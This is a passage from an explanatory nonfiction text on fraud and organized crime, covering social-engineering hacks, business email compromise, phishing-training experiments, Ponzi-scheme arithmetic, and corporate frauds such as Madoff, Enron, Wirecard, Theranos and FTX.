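These hackers were young, but they still needed technical skill. Prosecutors described Jubair and Flowers as "highly skilled with computers", and Jubair already had a conviction for hacking the chipmaker Nvidia. Deceiving the staff let them in without having to defeat the login system, which is usually the best-defended part of a network. They then had to find their way around an unfamiliar network and gain control of more of it, which most people could not do.

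Jubair and Flowers were much worse at turning access into money than at gaining it. The judge found that they acted mainly out of "selfish bravado". Hackers who want admiration have a reason to reveal crimes that a professional thief would hide. Jubair broadcast the attack live, and Flowers kept a video of it on his laptop, which became key evidence against them.

Some members of the group made a lot of money, if the American charges are right. Krebs (2026), in *Scattered Spider Hackers Plead Guilty on Day 1 of Trial*, reports that prosecutors link Jubair and others to 120 intrusions between 2022 and 2025, and say that victims paid at least $115 million in ransoms. How the hackers divided it is unknown. According to the American complaint, investigators seized about $36 million in cryptocurrency in 2024 from a server that Jubair allegedly controlled. Like Davies's fraudsters, the hackers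 we know about are mostly those who got caught. States can steal more. North Korean hackers took about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in 2025.

### Asking the accounts department

A fraudster can deceive the person who makes a company's payments without breaking into its network. In business email compromise, he sends a message that seems to come from a manager or supplier, or takes over that person's real mailbox, and asks an employee to pay money into a different account. The employee thinks he is paying an ordinary bill.

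Between 2013 and 2015, the Lithuanian Evaldas Rimasauskas obtained more than $120 million from Google and Facebook in this way. Both companies bought equipment from a Taiwanese manufacturer, so he registered a company in Latvia with the same name, and he and his accomplices sent them invoices. In 2019 a New York court sentenced him to five years in prison, and he agreed to forfeit nearly $50 million. His scheme brought in about a thousand times as much as the Twitter takeover, though he had much less power over either company than Clark had over Twitter. Google and Facebook were used to paying the manufacturer huge sums, so the size of the bills did not give him away.

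The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center recorded $3 billion in losses from business email compromise in 2025, up from about $2.8 billion in 2024. Only investment fraud cost more, at $8.6 billion. These figures include only losses that victims reported, and they do not show how much the criminals kept after paying helpers and losing some transfers to bank freezes.

Checking a request with colleagues does not help if fraudsters are impersonating them. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong received a message about a secret payment and suspected a fraud. He then joined a video call with AI-generated imitations of his finance director and other colleagues, and paid out about $25 million. Like the mark in Maurer's fake betting shop, he had looked for evidence and found what the fraudsters had supplied. Victims reported losing nearly $893 million to fraud that used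 AI in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*, though that figure includes only cases in which somebody realised that AI was involved.

### Does training help?

Many companies train their staff by sending them fake phishing emails, which imitate messages that trick people into opening a harmful link or giving away a password. Anyone who clicks sees a page of advice. Two large field experiments suggest this training does very little.

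Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed 14,773 employees of a large company for 15 months. Some employees saw a voluntary training page after falling for a fake email, and others did not. Those who received the training became more likely to fall for later emails. One possible reason is that it gave them a false sense that the company was protecting them.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, reports an experiment on more than 19,500 employees of a Californian hospital system. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of four kinds of training or to a control group, whose members saw an ordinary error page if they clicked. Over eight months and ten fake emails, training cut the average failure rate by only 2 percent. More than half of all training sessions ended within ten seconds. The failure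 rate also didn't depend on how recently someone had taken the annual security course, which came from Mitnick's old company, KnowBe4.

The choice of email mattered far more. Dull ones caught 1 or 2 percent of recipients, while the most effective caught over 30 percent. People who finished an interactive lesson were 19 percent less likely to click on a later email, but they may have been more careful to begin with. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) describes a related problem with companies' own records. Firms often train the employees who have already clicked, so a simple comparison of trained and untrained staff confuses the lesson's effect with the habits of the people who took it. The hospital trial avoided this problem by assigning training at random.

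Even a better course would struggle, because an attacker may need only one person to click. If he writes to 100 employees who each have a 10 percent chance of clicking, the chance that nobody clicks is 0.9 to the 100th power, or about 1 in 38,000. If training lowers each person's chance to 8 percent, the chance that nobody clicks rises to about 1 in 4,200, so somebody will still almost certainly click.

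Defenders, like attackers, may need only one person, in their case someone who reports the email. If each of 100 employees has a 5 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody does is about 1 in 170. Lain and colleagues gave employees a button for reporting suspicious messages. They found that a company could detect a new campaign within minutes and that people kept reporting throughout the experiment. Short warnings on suspicious emails also worked, and longer explanations added little.

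Neither experiment tested telephone calls to a help desk, so they are not direct evidence of how hackers got into MGM or TfL. But they suggest that a company should not make its security depend on each employee's judgement. It can require a second person to call the supplier on a number already on file before approving a change of bank details. It can also give staff physical keys to plug in when they log in. Google said in 2018 that none of its more than 85,000 employees had lost a work account to phishing since it began requiring such keys in 2017.

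However, people also lose keys and then call the help desk. After the 2024 attack, TfL made all 27,000 of its employees reset their passwords in person. Nobody can pass that check over the phone, but it is too slow to use every time somebody forgets a password.

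## How do Ponzi schemes grow, and why do they collapse?

Unlike most of the con artists and hackers described so far, who took what they could and left, someone who runs a Ponzi scheme stays and pays his victims. He tells them he has invested their money well, but the "profits" he hands out are the deposits of later investors. These payments work like the small win that Maurer's con men allowed the mark, except that the winners go home and tell their friends.

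### Charles Ponzi

In 1919 Charles Ponzi, an Italian immigrant in Boston who had been to prison more than once, learned about international reply coupons. People sent these vouchers abroad so that the recipient could exchange them for return postage. Several European currencies had fallen sharply after the First World War, so a coupon bought in Italy cost less than the American stamps it could buy. Nobody could trade enough coupons to get rich, but Ponzi sold notes that promised to double an investor's money in 90 days.

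Ponzi's scheme took in about $10 million in seven months, including $200,000 on its last day, 26 July 1920. By then the *Boston Post* was asking questions. The financial journalist Clarence Barron calculated that Ponzi would have needed about 160 million coupons to back his business, and only about 27,000 were in circulation. Ponzi agreed to take no more deposits while an auditor went through his books. He repaid about $5 million to investors who asked for it, but at his trial he still owed $7 million and had about $2 million. *The mathematics of Ponzi schemes* (Artzrouni, 2009) reports that investors spent seven years in court to recover 37 cents on the dollar. Ponzi served ten years in prison and died a pauper in Rio de Janeiro in 1949.

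### The arithmetic

Suppose a fraudster takes in deposits of D in the first year, and deposits grow at a rate g a year. He promises a return of r a year and earns nothing. His investors each year withdraw a share w of the balance shown on their statements. Call the total of those paper balances B. Then, each year,

change in B = deposits + rB − wB

change in cash = deposits − wB

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

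change in cash = change in B − rB

So cash rises only while the paper balances grow faster than r. They grow very fast at first because they start from zero. In the long run they grow at g, the growth rate of deposits, or at r − w, the rate at which old balances compound, whichever is higher. Since r − w is always less than r, cash can last indefinitely only if g is at least r.

Suppose that deposits stay at $10 million a year, the promised return is 10 percent, and investors withdraw 10 percent of their paper balances each year. The withdrawals cancel the fictitious interest, so the balances rise by $10 million a year. In year 10 the balances reach $100 million, withdrawals equal deposits, and the scheme's cash peaks at $50 million. In year 20 the cash is gone. Investors have paid in $200 million and taken out $200 million, and they still believe they own another $200 million.

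The table compares this scheme with three variations, all starting with deposits of $10 million a year.

| Promised return | Withdrawn each year | Growth of deposits | Cash runs out | Still owed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | none | year 20 | $200m |
| 10% | 5% | none | year 25 | $503m |
| 5% | 5% | none | year 40 | $400m |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | never | no limit |

Persuading investors to leave their money in keeps a scheme going five years longer but more than doubles the final debt. Promising lower returns prolongs it more. In theory, the scheme in the last row never fails, but it needs deposits of about $1.5 billion a year by year 50 and $220 billion a year by year 100.

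The mathematician Artzrouni published a fuller version of this model, in which the fraudster can earn some real interest, start with a lump sum from investors and add his own money. A scheme that starts with nothing, as Ponzi's did, survives if deposits grow faster than the promised return. A large lump sum at the start can make even a fast-growing scheme collapse, because the first investors may withdraw more than they paid in before enough new money arrives. The fraudster can also rescue a slow-growing scheme by subsidising it, but this can be extremely expensive. In one of Artzrouni's examples, investors deposit $1 million a year at a promised 15 percent, and the manager, who actually earns 4 percent, has to put in about $275 million.

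Artzrouni also fitted the model to Ponzi's scheme. He estimated that deposits had doubled about every five weeks, while each debt took 90 days to double, so the scheme was still gaining cash when it closed. It held about $7.8 million against debts of $12 million. If deposits had levelled off at $200,000 a day, the cash would have lasted roughly nine more months. If they had kept growing at the same rate for another year, they would have passed $260 million a day, roughly what the whole American economy then produced. The fit is crude, as Artzrouni says, because he had only a few figures and had to infer how fast people withdrew. But it suggests that newspapers and officials stopped Ponzi well before he would have run out of money.

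### Bernard Madoff

Bernard Madoff's scheme lasted far longer. He ran a respected New York brokerage and had chaired the Nasdaq stock market. In a separate business, he managed money for clients and reported returns of around 10 percent a year. At that rate, a debt takes about seven years to double. The modest reported returns probably slowed withdrawals too. Someone who has just doubled his money in three months has good reason to withdraw it, whereas Madoff's clients could treat their accounts as savings.

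Much of the money came through feeder funds, investment firms that passed their own clients' money to Madoff. The largest, Fairfield Greenwich, had $7.5 billion invested with him, according to InvestmentNews' *Whistleblower faults Madoff feeder fund* (2009). Feeder funds earned fees on the money they passed on, so they had little reason to question him.

Harry Markopolos worked for a Boston investment firm that wanted to compete with Madoff, and in late 1999 his employers asked him to copy Madoff's strategy. Madoff said he bought 30 to 35 large American stocks and used options, which are contracts to buy or sell at a set price, to limit both gains and losses. In *Testimony of Harry Markopolos* (2009), prepared for Congress, Markopolos explained why he didn't believe this. Madoff reported only three losing months out of 87, while the American stock market fell in 28 of those months. His returns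 also had a correlation of just 6 percent with the market, when a strategy built on large stocks should have shown 30 to 60 percent. Markopolos said it took him less than four hours to prove a fraud.

Markopolos did not know at first whether Madoff was inventing the returns or earning them illegally by trading ahead of his brokerage customers' orders. In 2002 he met 14 French and Swiss private banks and funds, and all of them boasted that Madoff had closed his fund to new investors but would still take money from them. This suggested a Ponzi scheme, which needs new money. Someone trading ahead of his customers would not want more, because it would lower his returns and make him easier to catch.

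Markopolos later saw signs that Madoff was short of cash. In 2005 Madoff tried to borrow from a large European bank. In 2007 a firm was selling a product that let investors borrow to put three times as much into Madoff's fund. Madoff also reported double-digit returns up to 2000 but only single-digit returns afterwards. Markopolos thought he had lowered them to save cash. Lower reported returns did reduce what Madoff owed investors, but he may also have wanted to look plausible while share prices were falling.

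### Why the regulator missed it

Markopolos sent his evidence to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, several times between 2000 and 2008. His account of its staff is angry and one-sided, but the SEC's inspector general, David Kotz, confirmed the main points. Kotz's team searched about 3.7 million emails and interviewed 122 people. He summarised the results at a September 2009 hearing, published as the Senate Banking Committee's *Oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission's Failure* (2010).

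Between 1992 and 2008 the SEC received six substantial complaints about Madoff and opened two investigations and three examinations. Nobody checked his trades with an independent party. In one examination, staff drafted a letter asking another regulator for his trading data but did not send it, because they thought the data would take too long to read. Kotz pointed out that there would have been almost no data, since Madoff was not trading for his clients. In another examination, a financial institution that Madoff had named reported no activity in his account, and the official who learned this did not tell the examiners.

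These two examinations ran at the same time in different offices, and neither team knew about the other until Madoff mentioned it. He sat with junior examiners for hours, dropped names and told them he was on the shortlist to run the SEC. When they asked for things he did not want to give them, he became aggressive, and their superiors gave them little support. He also steered them towards investigating whether he was trading ahead of his customers, which was safe for him.

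The staff were harder on Markopolos, discounting his complaint partly because he was not an insider and partly because they thought he wanted a reward. But the law offered a possible reward only for exposing trading ahead of customers, which he had called unlikely. Kotz was writing after the fraud had been exposed, which makes any warning look clearer, but checking trades with a third party is the most basic step in a Ponzi investigation. Staff could miss it without being corrupt, and the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Investigation of Failure of the SEC To Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* found no evidence that any improper connection with Madoff had influenced their work.

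### The collapse and the money

The 2008 financial crisis ended Madoff's scheme. Fund managers needed cash, and many of their other investments were hard to sell without driving the price down. Madoff claimed to hold shares in large companies, which are easy to sell, so they withdrew from his fund first. The reputation for safety that had attracted their money now encouraged them to take it out. According to the criminal complaint, he told his family that clients had asked to withdraw about $7 billion. Police arrested him on 11 December 2008. He pleaded guilty, and a judge sentenced him to 150 years in prison, where he died in 2021.

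Early reports put Madoff's fraud at $50 billion or $65 billion, but most of that was fictitious profit. Irving Picard, the trustee appointed to liquidate Madoff's firm, puts the money actually taken from customers at about $20 billion in *A Message from SIPA Trustee Irving H. Picard*. By the same reasoning, the early investors in the worked example would have lost nothing if they had withdrawn as much as they put in, whatever their last statement showed.

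Picard, the Madoff trustee, has recovered much more than Ponzi's case would have suggested. Recoveries and agreed settlements totaled about $15.5 billion as of August 2026, according to his website (Madoff Trustee, 2026). A separate Justice Department fund paid over $4.3 billion to 40,930 victims (Sherwood News), who had recouped an average of 93.71 percent of their proven losses (Insurance Journal, 2025).

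The trustee could recover so much because most of the money had gone to other investors. Fortune (2018) reports that the recovered money came mainly from suing customers who had withdrawn more than they deposited. The widow of one of them, Jeffry Picower, returned $7.2 billion. But the trustee was still sending victims money in February 2026, more than 17 years after Madoff's arrest, according to SIPC (2026), the industry-funded body that protects customers of failed brokerages. Measuring losses by deposits also leaves out what honest investments would have earned in that time.

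### The ordinary Ponzi scheme

Madoff's fraud was unusual. In *Who Gets Swindled in Ponzi Schemes?* (2015), Deason, Rajgopal and colleagues studied 376 schemes that the SEC prosecuted between 1988 and 2012. The median scheme raised $14.7 million from 150 investors and lasted about three years. More than half had a single perpetrator. Most promised far lower returns than Ponzi had, with a median range of 12 to 25 percent a year. The median fraudster pocketed about $1 million.

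On average, the fraudsters kept 29 percent of what they raised. If the operator in the worked example took that share of every deposit, his cash would run out in year 14 instead of year 20. Keeping the scheme going indefinitely would require deposits to grow by about 14 percent a year instead of 10.

Many of these schemes were affinity frauds, in which the fraudster preys on a group he belongs to or claims to belong to. Shared religion played a part in 10 percent of cases and shared ethnicity in 7 percent, while 11 percent involved family or friends. Utah, where many people belong to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, had more than twice as many schemes per person as the next state, Colorado. Deason and colleagues also argue that schemes are more common in states where people trust strangers more, but the evidence is weak, because a correlation this strong would appear by chance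 about one time in eight even if there were no link.

In a study of Ponzi schemes caught by the SEC, schemes with affinity ties lasted longer, as did those aimed at the elderly. Schemes advertised through websites or the mass media lasted about 40 percent less time than others, perhaps because regulators saw the advertisements or because strangers stopped trusting the fraudster sooner. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, and schemes the SEC never noticed may differ from those it caught.

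A fraudster who recruits privately will eventually run out of friends to recruit, so he needs other people to recruit for him. The schemes that paid recruiters commissions or rewards raised significantly more money than those that didn't. WinCapita, a Finnish scheme that collapsed in 2008, admitted new members only if existing members invited them. It attracted more than 10,000 people, about 0.2 percent of Finland's population, and raised about €100 million, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Lessons from a Ponzi Scheme* (2016). Its victims included a military commander, professional athletes and company directors.

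Madoff's feeder funds did the same for him on a larger scale. He was Jewish, and in America he took money from many Jewish charities and families. Markopolos found that in Europe the funds drew in royal and aristocratic families because the funds' owners moved in those circles. This let Madoff reach people he had nothing in common with, without advertising.

Madoff could not hide how big the scheme had become, though. Using figures printed in the *Wall Street Journal*, Markopolos found in less than half an hour that there were too few options of the kind Madoff claimed to use for a fund of that size. Barron had caught Ponzi with the same test, by counting the coupons. Someone running a scheme of the median size, $14.7 million, could have told either story without needing more options or coupons than existed.

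## How do company frauds get past auditors, boards and investors?

Barron and Markopolos caught Ponzi schemes by counting coupons and options. A large company is harder to check this way, because it has thousands of contracts and usually does plenty of real business. Its shareholders depend on other people to watch the managers. An outside audit firm tests a sample of the records and signs the annual accounts, and a board of directors appoints the chief executive and can dismiss him. A control fraud, run by the people in charge of the company, has to get past all of them.

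Some fraudulent companies make their accounts so hard to follow that a false figure looks merely complicated. Others recruit respected supporters, each of whom seems to have checked the company's claims.

### Enron

Enron, a Houston energy company, grew from a pipeline operator into one of the largest traders of gas and electricity in America. Its revenue rose from $13.3 billion in 1996 to $100.8 billion in 2000, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Wrestling with Reform*, even though many of its new ventures failed and cost it billions.

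Enron used mark-to-market accounting, which values assets and contracts at what they would sell for today. This is easy for a share that trades every day, but Enron also applied it to contracts lasting 10 or 20 years, which had no market price. Its staff estimated all the future profits from a contract and reported them in the year they signed it. If the estimate proved too high, the company would later have to report a loss.

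Enron could avoid that by selling the contract to a special purpose entity, a separate company or partnership set up for a particular deal. Under the rules of the time, Enron could leave the entity's debts out of its own accounts if independent outsiders controlled the entity and put up at least 3 percent of the entity's capital.

Suppose a company borrows $60 million to set up a contract that it expects to bring in $15 million a year for ten years. (The numbers are invented and leave out interest.) It reports the whole expected profit, $90 million, in the first year. Then customers buy half as much as expected, so the contract will bring in only $75 million instead of $150 million. The company should report a $75 million loss, but instead it sells the contract to a partnership for $150 million. An outside investor puts up $4.5 million, or 3 percent of the price, and a bank lends the rest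 because the company promises to cover any shortfall.

The company now looks healthy. It has repaid its $60 million loan and has $90 million in cash to match the profit it reported, while the new debt of $145.5 million is in the partnership's accounts. But the contract will still bring in only $75 million, so the bank will eventually ask the company for the missing $70.5 million, which means that most of the reported profit was borrowed money. Enron often backed promises of this kind with its own shares, so those promises were worth least when Enron was in trouble.

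Andrew Fastow, Enron's finance director, told CFO magazine in 1999 why he moved debt off the company's balance sheet. Other firms would sign long contracts with Enron only if they trusted it to pay, so it needed a strong credit rating, and moving the debt protected that rating.

Some of the entities broke even these loose rules. Fastow wanted to take part in a 1997 partnership called Chewco. When Enron's lawyers said the company would have to disclose this, he put a subordinate, Michael Kopper, in charge instead, according to the Los Angeles Times (2002). Kopper received about $2 million in fees for apparently little work. Chewco also lacked the required 3 percent of genuine outside money, because Enron had put up security for part of it.

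Enron's board knew about a later partnership, LJM, and allowed Fastow to run it, even though he could then be on both sides of a deal. A U.S. Senate report found that the directors had approved LJM with few questions and that their controls on the conflict of interest were flawed. The auditor, Arthur Andersen, had briefed them on high-risk areas of the accounting but signed the accounts anyway, which reassured the directors. Andersen earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, about half of it for non-audit work. In *The Fall of Enron*, Healy and Palepu (2003) analysed how bad incentives among the intermediaries investors rely on may have contributed to the company's rise and fall.

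Enron mentioned the partnerships in its regulatory filings, but an internal inquiry led by the law professor William Powers called these disclosures "obtuse", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Internal Report Cites Extensive Abuse at Enron*. The inquiry blamed "failures at many levels by many people", according to CNN/Money's *Enron scathed in report* (2002).

A patient reader of Enron's accounts could still see that something was wrong. In late 2000 Jim Chanos, a short seller (an investor who profits when a share price falls), noticed that Enron earned about 7 percent on its capital, less than it paid to raise the money. In October 2001 the *Wall Street Journal* reported how much Fastow had made from the partnerships. Enron went bankrupt that December, four years after Chewco was created. A court-appointed examiner later calculated that Enron had owed about $22 billion at the end of 2000,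 though its accounts showed $10 billion. Fastow was sentenced to six years in prison, and the former chief executive, Jeffrey Skilling, spent about 12 years in custody.

### WorldCom

The American telephone company WorldCom used a much simpler trick. It paid other companies to carry its customers' calls, which was an ordinary running cost, like rent. From early 2001, its managers recorded some of these fees as the purchase of an asset. A company that spends $100 million on rent must deduct all of it from that year's profit. If it spends the same amount on a building that should last 20 years, it can deduct $5 million a year instead. Recording the rent as a building would therefore add $95 million to the first year's profit.

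WorldCom reported a profit of $1.4 billion for 2001, when honest accounts would have shown a loss. Its auditor, Andersen, looked for unusual changes in the figures from one period to the next. It found none, because each quarter managers moved just enough of the fees WorldCom paid to other phone companies out of expenses to keep the reported fees at about 42 percent of revenue.

Cynthia Cooper, who ran WorldCom's internal audit department, exposed the fraud. Her team worked partly at night to avoid attention, and one member found $500 million of spending on computer equipment with no invoices. She took the evidence to the board's audit committee in June 2002, five quarters after managers began recording fees as assets and about three years after they began falsifying accounts in other ways. The fraud eventually totaled about $11 billion. The chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, received a 25-year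 sentence.

### Wirecard

Wirecard was a German company that processed card payments for websites, many of them selling pornography or gambling. In 2018 it joined the DAX, the index of Germany's largest listed companies. Much of its reported profit came from three "third-party partners" in Dubai, Singapore and the Philippines. These firms supposedly processed card payments in Asia on Wirecard's behalf, as dpa-AFX's *Wirecard-Prozess* (2026) explains. Wirecard said that a trustee held its share of their earnings in trust accounts as security against refunds. That would explain why Wirecard could not spend the large profits it reported.

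An auditor can check a bank balance by writing to the bank. The *Financial Times* reported that Wirecard's auditors, EY, failed for three years to get confirmation directly from the Singapore bank that supposedly held the money, and relied on documents from the trustee and Wirecard itself. When EY did contact two banks in the Philippines in 2020, both said the account documents were forgeries. On 18 June Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion was missing, and a week later it was insolvent, according to Kurier's *Milliarden-Betrug bei Wirecard*. (Other reports put the missing sum at €1.7 billion.)

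Dan McCrum of the *Financial Times* began publishing doubts about Wirecard's accounts in 2015, five years before the fraud came out. In January 2019 he and a colleague reported suspected forgery in its Singapore office, using documents from a lawyer who had worked there. BaFin, the German financial regulator, responded by acting against the critics. In February 2019 it banned investors from making new bets against Wirecard's shares for two months, its first such ban for a single company. In April it filed a criminal complaint against the two journalists and several short sellers, alleging market manipulation.

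BaFin had some grounds for suspicion. Short sellers profit from bad news whether or not it is true, and some earlier critics of Wirecard had been betting against it. Before the ban, Munich prosecutors had also passed on a claim of attempted extortion, though it came from Wirecard's side. Investors took the ban as a sign that the regulator believed the company, and the shares jumped by more than 10 percent. The prosecutors dropped the case against the journalists in September 2020, after Wirecard had collapsed.

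Estimates of the damage vary widely. Kurier reports that about 50,000 shareholders lost €24 billion, but that is roughly the company's peak market value, and most of them had bought at lower prices. The indictment put the loss at €3 billion. The judges were using a figure of at least €747 million for sentencing.

Markus Braun, Wirecard's former chief executive, has been in custody since July 2020. He says that the partners' business was real, and that people around Jan Marsalek, the sales director, stole its profits without his knowledge. The presiding judge said in September 2026 that the court had found no sign that the business existed and no evidence of the theft Braun described. Oliver Bellenhaus, who ran Wirecard's business in Dubai, has largely confirmed the charges. dpa's *Wirecard* reported in December 2026 that the court planned to give its verdict on 14 January 2027, though the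 date could slip. Braun faces up to 15 years in prison. He lost most of his fortune in the collapse because he had put it into Wirecard shares.

Marsalek left Austria by private plane the day after Wirecard's admission and has been hiding in Russia. In May 2025 a London court sentenced six Bulgarians for spying for Russia. Prosecutors said Marsalek had directed the group.

### Theranos

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003, when she was 19, and soon left university to run it. She said its machine could run a wide range of tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. Duffy and Gold (2026) report in *Elizabeth Holmes asks President Donald Trump to let her out of prison* that the company raised $945 million and reached a valuation of $9 billion. The machine actually handled only about a dozen kinds of test, and the laboratory ran the others on ordinary commercial machines, some of which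 staff had altered to work with small samples.

Holmes had no degree, no medical training and no business record, so she relied on other people's reputations. Her directors included two former US secretaries of state, George Shultz and Henry Kissinger, a former defence secretary, William Perry, and a retired general, James Mattis. They knew a great deal about government and war, but hardly any of the board had medical training. Investors assumed that these men had looked into the company before joining its board. The directors' careers also made it easier to believe Holmes's false claim that the American military was using her machines.

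Theranos's contract with Walgreens, a large American pharmacy chain, suggested that someone had tested the product. Walgreens stores began offering Theranos tests in 2013, eventually at about 40 locations. Scientists at Johns Hopkins University had given Walgreens a positive opinion, but they had seen only data that Theranos brought to a meeting. Walgreens also hired a laboratory consultant, Kevin Hunter, who warned it that Theranos had refused to let him see its laboratory. According to *Bad Blood* (2018), by the journalist John Carreyrou, Walgreens executives went ahead because they feared a rival chain would sign with Theranos instead.

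Holmes also faked an endorsement from the drug company Pfizer. She added its logo, without permission, to a favourable report that she sent to Walgreens and investors. Pfizer's own scientists had looked at Theranos and were not persuaded.

Few investors pressed Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of Theranos. Lisa Peterson, who managed money for the DeVos family, testified at the trial that she had not pushed harder because she feared Theranos would shut the family out. The family invested $100 million. Google's venture capital arm sent an employee to Walgreens for a blood test. Staff wanted to take ordinary tubes of blood from his arm, and the firm did not invest.

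Carreyrou exposed Theranos in the *Wall Street Journal* in October 2015, 12 years after Holmes founded it and two years after the first tests at Walgreens. Two of his sources were young former employees, Erika Cheung and Tyler Shultz. Tyler had already told his grandfather, George Shultz, that the tests did not work, but George believed Holmes.

In 2022 separate juries convicted Holmes and her deputy, Ramesh Balwani, of fraud, and in 2025 an appeals court upheld both verdicts and an order to repay $452 million. In March 2026 a judge cut Holmes's sentence by a year, to 10 years and three months, after sentencing guidelines changed. She is due to move to a halfway house in August 2027 and to be released in February 2030, according to Hindustan Times' *Theranos founder Elizabeth Holmes will soon move to halfway house*. She has also asked President Trump to release her early. The Justice Department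 still listed that request as pending in autumn 2026, according to The Daily Beast's *Elizabeth Holmes Gets Shock Early Prison Release After Trump Plea*.

### FTX

FTX was an exchange where customers bought, sold and stored cryptocurrency. Sam Bankman-Fried, who already owned a trading firm called Alameda Research, founded it in 2019. FTX told customers that it kept their money safe, but many of them sent their deposits to bank accounts that Alameda controlled. FTX's software also let Alameda, unlike other customers, run up a negative balance of billions of dollars.

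People who wondered whether FTX was sound could point to many supporters:

- Well-known investment funds bought shares in it. Temasek, which is owned by Singapore's government, said it had spent about eight months investigating and had reviewed FTX's audited accounts.
- Two accounting firms had audited FTX, one covering the American business and the other the international one. Neither audited Alameda, where the money was going. The SEC later accused the international auditor of failing to understand the risk in the relationship between the two companies.
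- Bankman-Fried testified before Congress and gave lavishly to politicians and charities.
- FTX advertised during the Super Bowl, and the quarterback Tom Brady and the comedian Larry David endorsed it, as Associated Press' *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried’s fraud conviction* (2026) recalls.

The appeals court found that Bankman-Fried had spent customers' money on political contributions, property and investments. The donations helped to make him look like a responsible public figure, which brought in more deposits.

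On 2 November 2022 the news site CoinDesk published details of Alameda's balance sheet. Its largest asset was a digital token that FTX had created, so Alameda's wealth depended heavily on FTX's reputation. A rival exchange announced that it would sell its holding of the token, and customers rushed to withdraw. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, about three and a half years after it opened. Customers lost about $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and lenders $1.3 billion.

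In November 2023 a jury convicted Bankman-Fried, and he later received a 25-year sentence. He argued on appeal that the trial judge should have let him present evidence that FTX had enough assets to repay its customers. The bankruptcy managers did recover enough to repay most customers the value of their accounts at the time of the collapse. But in June 2026 the appeals court rejected his argument, ruling that he had defrauded customers as soon as he moved their money to Alameda, even if he sincerely meant to return it, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Sam Bankman-Fried loses bid to overturn crypto fraud conviction*. He could leave prison in 2044. He has asked Trump for a pardon, but the White House has publicly declined, according to Protos' *Sam Bankman-Fried needs favor from Trump after failed appeal*.

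### Frank

A trial in 2025 showed that an independent company's check can miss a fraud entirely. Charlie Javice ran Frank, a website that helped American students apply for financial aid. In 2021 she sold it for $175 million to JPMorgan Chase, the country's largest bank, which wanted to offer accounts to Frank's young customers. She said Frank had 4.25 million customers, which put the price at about $41 each. It had fewer than 300,000, so the bank paid nearly $600 each.

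JPMorgan asked for proof of Frank's customers before it bought the company. Javice asked an engineer at Frank to create a list of artificial customers, and when he refused she paid a mathematics professor $18,000 to do it. She cited the students' privacy as a reason not to give the bank the list, so they agreed that a data company would examine it instead. The data company confirmed that the list had the right number of entries and that the fields contained names, addresses and so on, but nobody had asked it to check whether the people existed.

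The bank discovered the fraud a few months after the purchase, when it emailed a trial advertisement to 400,000 of the supposed customers. Only 28 percent of the emails arrived, and about a hundred people clicked through to the website. A New York jury convicted Javice in March 2025. That September, Judge Alvin Hellerstein criticised the bank's checks too, but said he was "punishing her conduct and not JPMorgan's stupidity", and sentenced her to just over seven years.

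### Why each backer relied on the others

Investigating a company costs money, and a backer who thinks others have already done it gains little by repeating the work. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an investor is considering putting $100 million into a start-up that four respected backers have already joined. He believes that one such company in ten is a fraud and that a proper investigation exposes a fraud four times in five. An honest company always passes, and he would lose his whole investment in a fraud. His risk depends on whether the other four investigated properly.

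| Earlier backers | Chance of fraud | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| All four investigated separately | about 1 in 5,600 | $18,000 |
| One investigated and three relied on him | 1 in 46 | $2.2 million |
| None investigated | 1 in 10 | $10 million |

If all four earlier backers investigated, the investor would waste $200,000 by paying for a fifth investigation. If none did, that investigation would save him $8 million on average. But he can see only that four people joined, so he can easily assume they all investigated when none did. If the earlier backers reasoned the same way, each acted sensibly and nobody investigated. Davies's crooked geologist profits from the same kind of mistake.

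Many backers also made some checks, but not the ones that mattered. A diplomat on the Theranos board could judge Holmes's character and contacts, and an auditor of FTX could examine FTX itself. Each had reason to think the rest was someone else's job. People who asked too many questions also risked losing the deal to a competitor, as Peterson and the Walgreens executives feared.

Most companies with eminent directors, famous investors and audited accounts are honest, so relying on these endorsements usually works. Books rarely cover the honest companies, so the famous frauds don't show how much an endorsement is worth on average. Measuring that would require comparing endorsed companies with similar ones without endorsements, and counting undiscovered frauds in both groups.

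The backers who set aside a specific warning are harder to defend. Walgreens had Hunter's complaint that he could not see the laboratory, BaFin had the *Financial Times* reports, and George Shultz had a warning from his grandson. All three had already taken the company's side in some way and, like Goffman's marks, would have had to admit a mistake to act on what they heard.

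## What does violence gain for criminal organizations, and what does it cost them?

Enron and FTX could enforce their contracts in court until their frauds came out. People who sell heroin or run an illegal lottery can't, so many of them turn to someone with a reputation for violence to make others keep their word.

### Selling protection

The sociologist Diego Gambetta built his account of the Sicilian Mafia on this need. In *The Sicilian Mafia* (1993), he argued that its main business is selling private protection, which means enforcing deals and keeping customers safe from rivals in place of the state.

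Gambetta's simplest example came from a cattle breeder. When a butcher came to buy an animal, each man expected the other to cheat, so they both paid a third man a percentage to guarantee the deal. They did not have to trust each other as long as they both feared the guarantor. He also had a reason to keep them suspicious, because they would not need him if they trusted each other.

Protection was not always an illegal trade. The economist Oriana Bandiera describes how the mafia first sold it to landowners whom the state did not protect from thieves. Feudal lords had kept private armies, and when their estates broke up, the fighters became available for hire. An Italian parliamentary inquiry in the 1880s shows that the mafia was much more common in towns that grew citrus fruit, then a very profitable crop. That fits Gambetta's account, since a valuable crop attracts both thieves and guards.

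Violence takes men and weapons, attracts the police and invites revenge. A reputation for violence achieves much of the same effect with few of these drawbacks, and Gambetta thought this set protection apart from other goods. A carmaker with a good reputation sells more cars but still has to build each one, whereas a mafioso whom everyone fears may never have to use violence to protect his customers.

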